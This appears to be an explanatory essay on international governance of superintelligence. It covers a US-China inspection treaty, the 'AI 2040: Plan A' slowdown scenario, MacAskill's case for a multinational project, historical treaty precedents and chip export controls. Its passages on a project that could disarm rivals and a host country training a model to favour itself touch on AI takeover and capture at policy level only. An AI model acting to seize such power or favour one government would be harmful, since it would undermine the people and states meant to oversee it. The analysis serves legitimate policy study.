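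Ordering an inspection would also require consensus on an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, although no country has ever requested such an inspection. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both countries use their own intelligence services, and a veto would itself be a warning. A proven breach would lead to sanctions, and governments could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

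The treaty's other problem is that it may be outdated. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up research much, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive and much more difficult.

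### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries would carry out the Plan A scenario, to which its writer contributed. They would take joint control of new chips, find 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. They would raise the permitted level of AI ability together and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Those machines would then spend years on alignment research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either country would eventually be able to halt the chips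 in these data centres at any time.

The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips. The project's forecasters calculate that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan ends in 2040. Agreements also tend to collapse. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026.

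Chips would accumulate during this slowdown too, so if the deal failed, Plan A would have both countries destroy the data centres they had built since signing. Daniel Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this would return them to their position before the deal (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Destroying the data centres may be the plan's least believable step, because each government would have to give up its most valuable computers just as it began to fear the other.

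Each country would regulate its own companies, and hundreds of officials on both sides would stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American methods and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how each side would see the other's computers but not how the two sides would make decisions. Both objections are serious. Even perfect inspections would not resolve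 a disagreement over when to raise the permitted level.

### A joint project and world government

States could also build superintelligence together. William MacAskill argues for considering this in *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026). He argues that, by default, the governing board of the first project to build artificial general intelligence would decide whose instructions the machines follow. If the machines then improved themselves very quickly, the project could automate the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had intended to create one.

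He does not claim that this is certain. Rivals might catch up, or threaten war unless the project shared its models. But if it is a real possibility, he thinks it strengthens the case for a project with these features:

- Governments lead it, because nobody designed company boards to hold political power.
- Several countries control it, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- Those countries are democracies. He doubts that the United States would accept a vote for every country, and thinks that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters much more than going from there to eight billion.
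- Its rules expire after a fixed time, and members then negotiate new ones with the help of better advice.
- Each country has a fixed share of the votes, roughly in line with its size. Otherwise a country could gain power by creating digital citizens.
- Countries outside the project receive large benefits and believable assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. China would be outside the project. Because the project could soon disarm everyone, its promises would be worth little unless outsiders kept some control over it. They might, for example, own some of the data centres or hold one of the keys needed to run the model. Without such control, they would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

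Members would also have to watch each other, because the country that hosted the project could copy the model or train it to favour its own government. MacAskill's expiry date also depends on whoever controls the machines still being willing to negotiate when that date arrives.

### Older models

| Model | What made it work or fail | Does AI share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy plans, 1946 | Neither side would take the first step | Yes |
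| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Inspectors can measure nuclear material, and countries that accept inspection get civilian technology | Partly. They can count chips, but anyone can copy a method |
| CERN, 1954 | European countries shared a costly machine whose results had little military or commercial value | No |
| Intelsat, 1964 | America had the satellites but needed partners and ground stations abroad | For now |

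In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Five days later the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb and tested it in 1949, proposed destroying existing bombs first. America and China could easily repeat this argument, with one side demanding inspections before it shared chips and the other demanding chips first. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with small confidence-building measures and proceeding in stages, so that neither side has to risk much at once.

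The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. It could not rely on the UN Security Council for enforcement, since both America and China have a veto there.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent. It let Soviet and American inspectors stand outside a missile factory in each other's country and scan the vehicles that left. The two rivals accepted this for years despite their distrust. However, the inspectors were looking for large missiles, and scanning vehicles would not reveal a better method for training AI. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

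CERN is a poor model for an agreement on AI because a few companies can already afford to build frontier AI, and the results are worth a great deal to armies and investors. Intelsat, which ran a shared network of communications satellites, fits somewhat better. Its first agreement was temporary and gave the United States 61% of the votes. Under the permanent agreement, from 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. MacAskill borrows his idea of an expiry date from Intelsat. The United States gave up control partly because the network was worth more with other countries in it. The country now depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for chips, so it has a similar reason to share control of AI, but a superintelligence that could design and run its own factories would remove that reason.

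### Whether restraint gives away the lead

Critics say that any restraint gives the lead to rivals. This objection is weak against a deal that binds both sides and lets each detect the other's cheating in time to respond. It is much stronger against a country that slows down first and hopes others will follow.

How long a leading country can wait depends on its lead and its rivals' speed. If the leader stops while $L$ months ahead, and a rival works at a fraction $v$ of the leader's old speed, the rival catches up after $L/v$ months. A six-month lead therefore lasts six months against a rival working at the leader's old speed, and a year against one working at half that speed. If a rival steals a copy of the leader's best model, it can catch up almost immediately.

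Controls on chips are meant to lower $v$, and security against theft protects $L$. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China on safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, though it calls the lead fragile. Kokotajlo says that Chinese companies largely build on American research, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

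The controls also strain relations between the United States and China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China could respond by restricting its exports of critical minerals again. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

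Export controls on chips give the United States something to trade. China wants the chips, and it might admit inspectors in return for a supply that both sides could track. But Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the United States does so without asking for inspections, it will have less to offer in exchange for them later.
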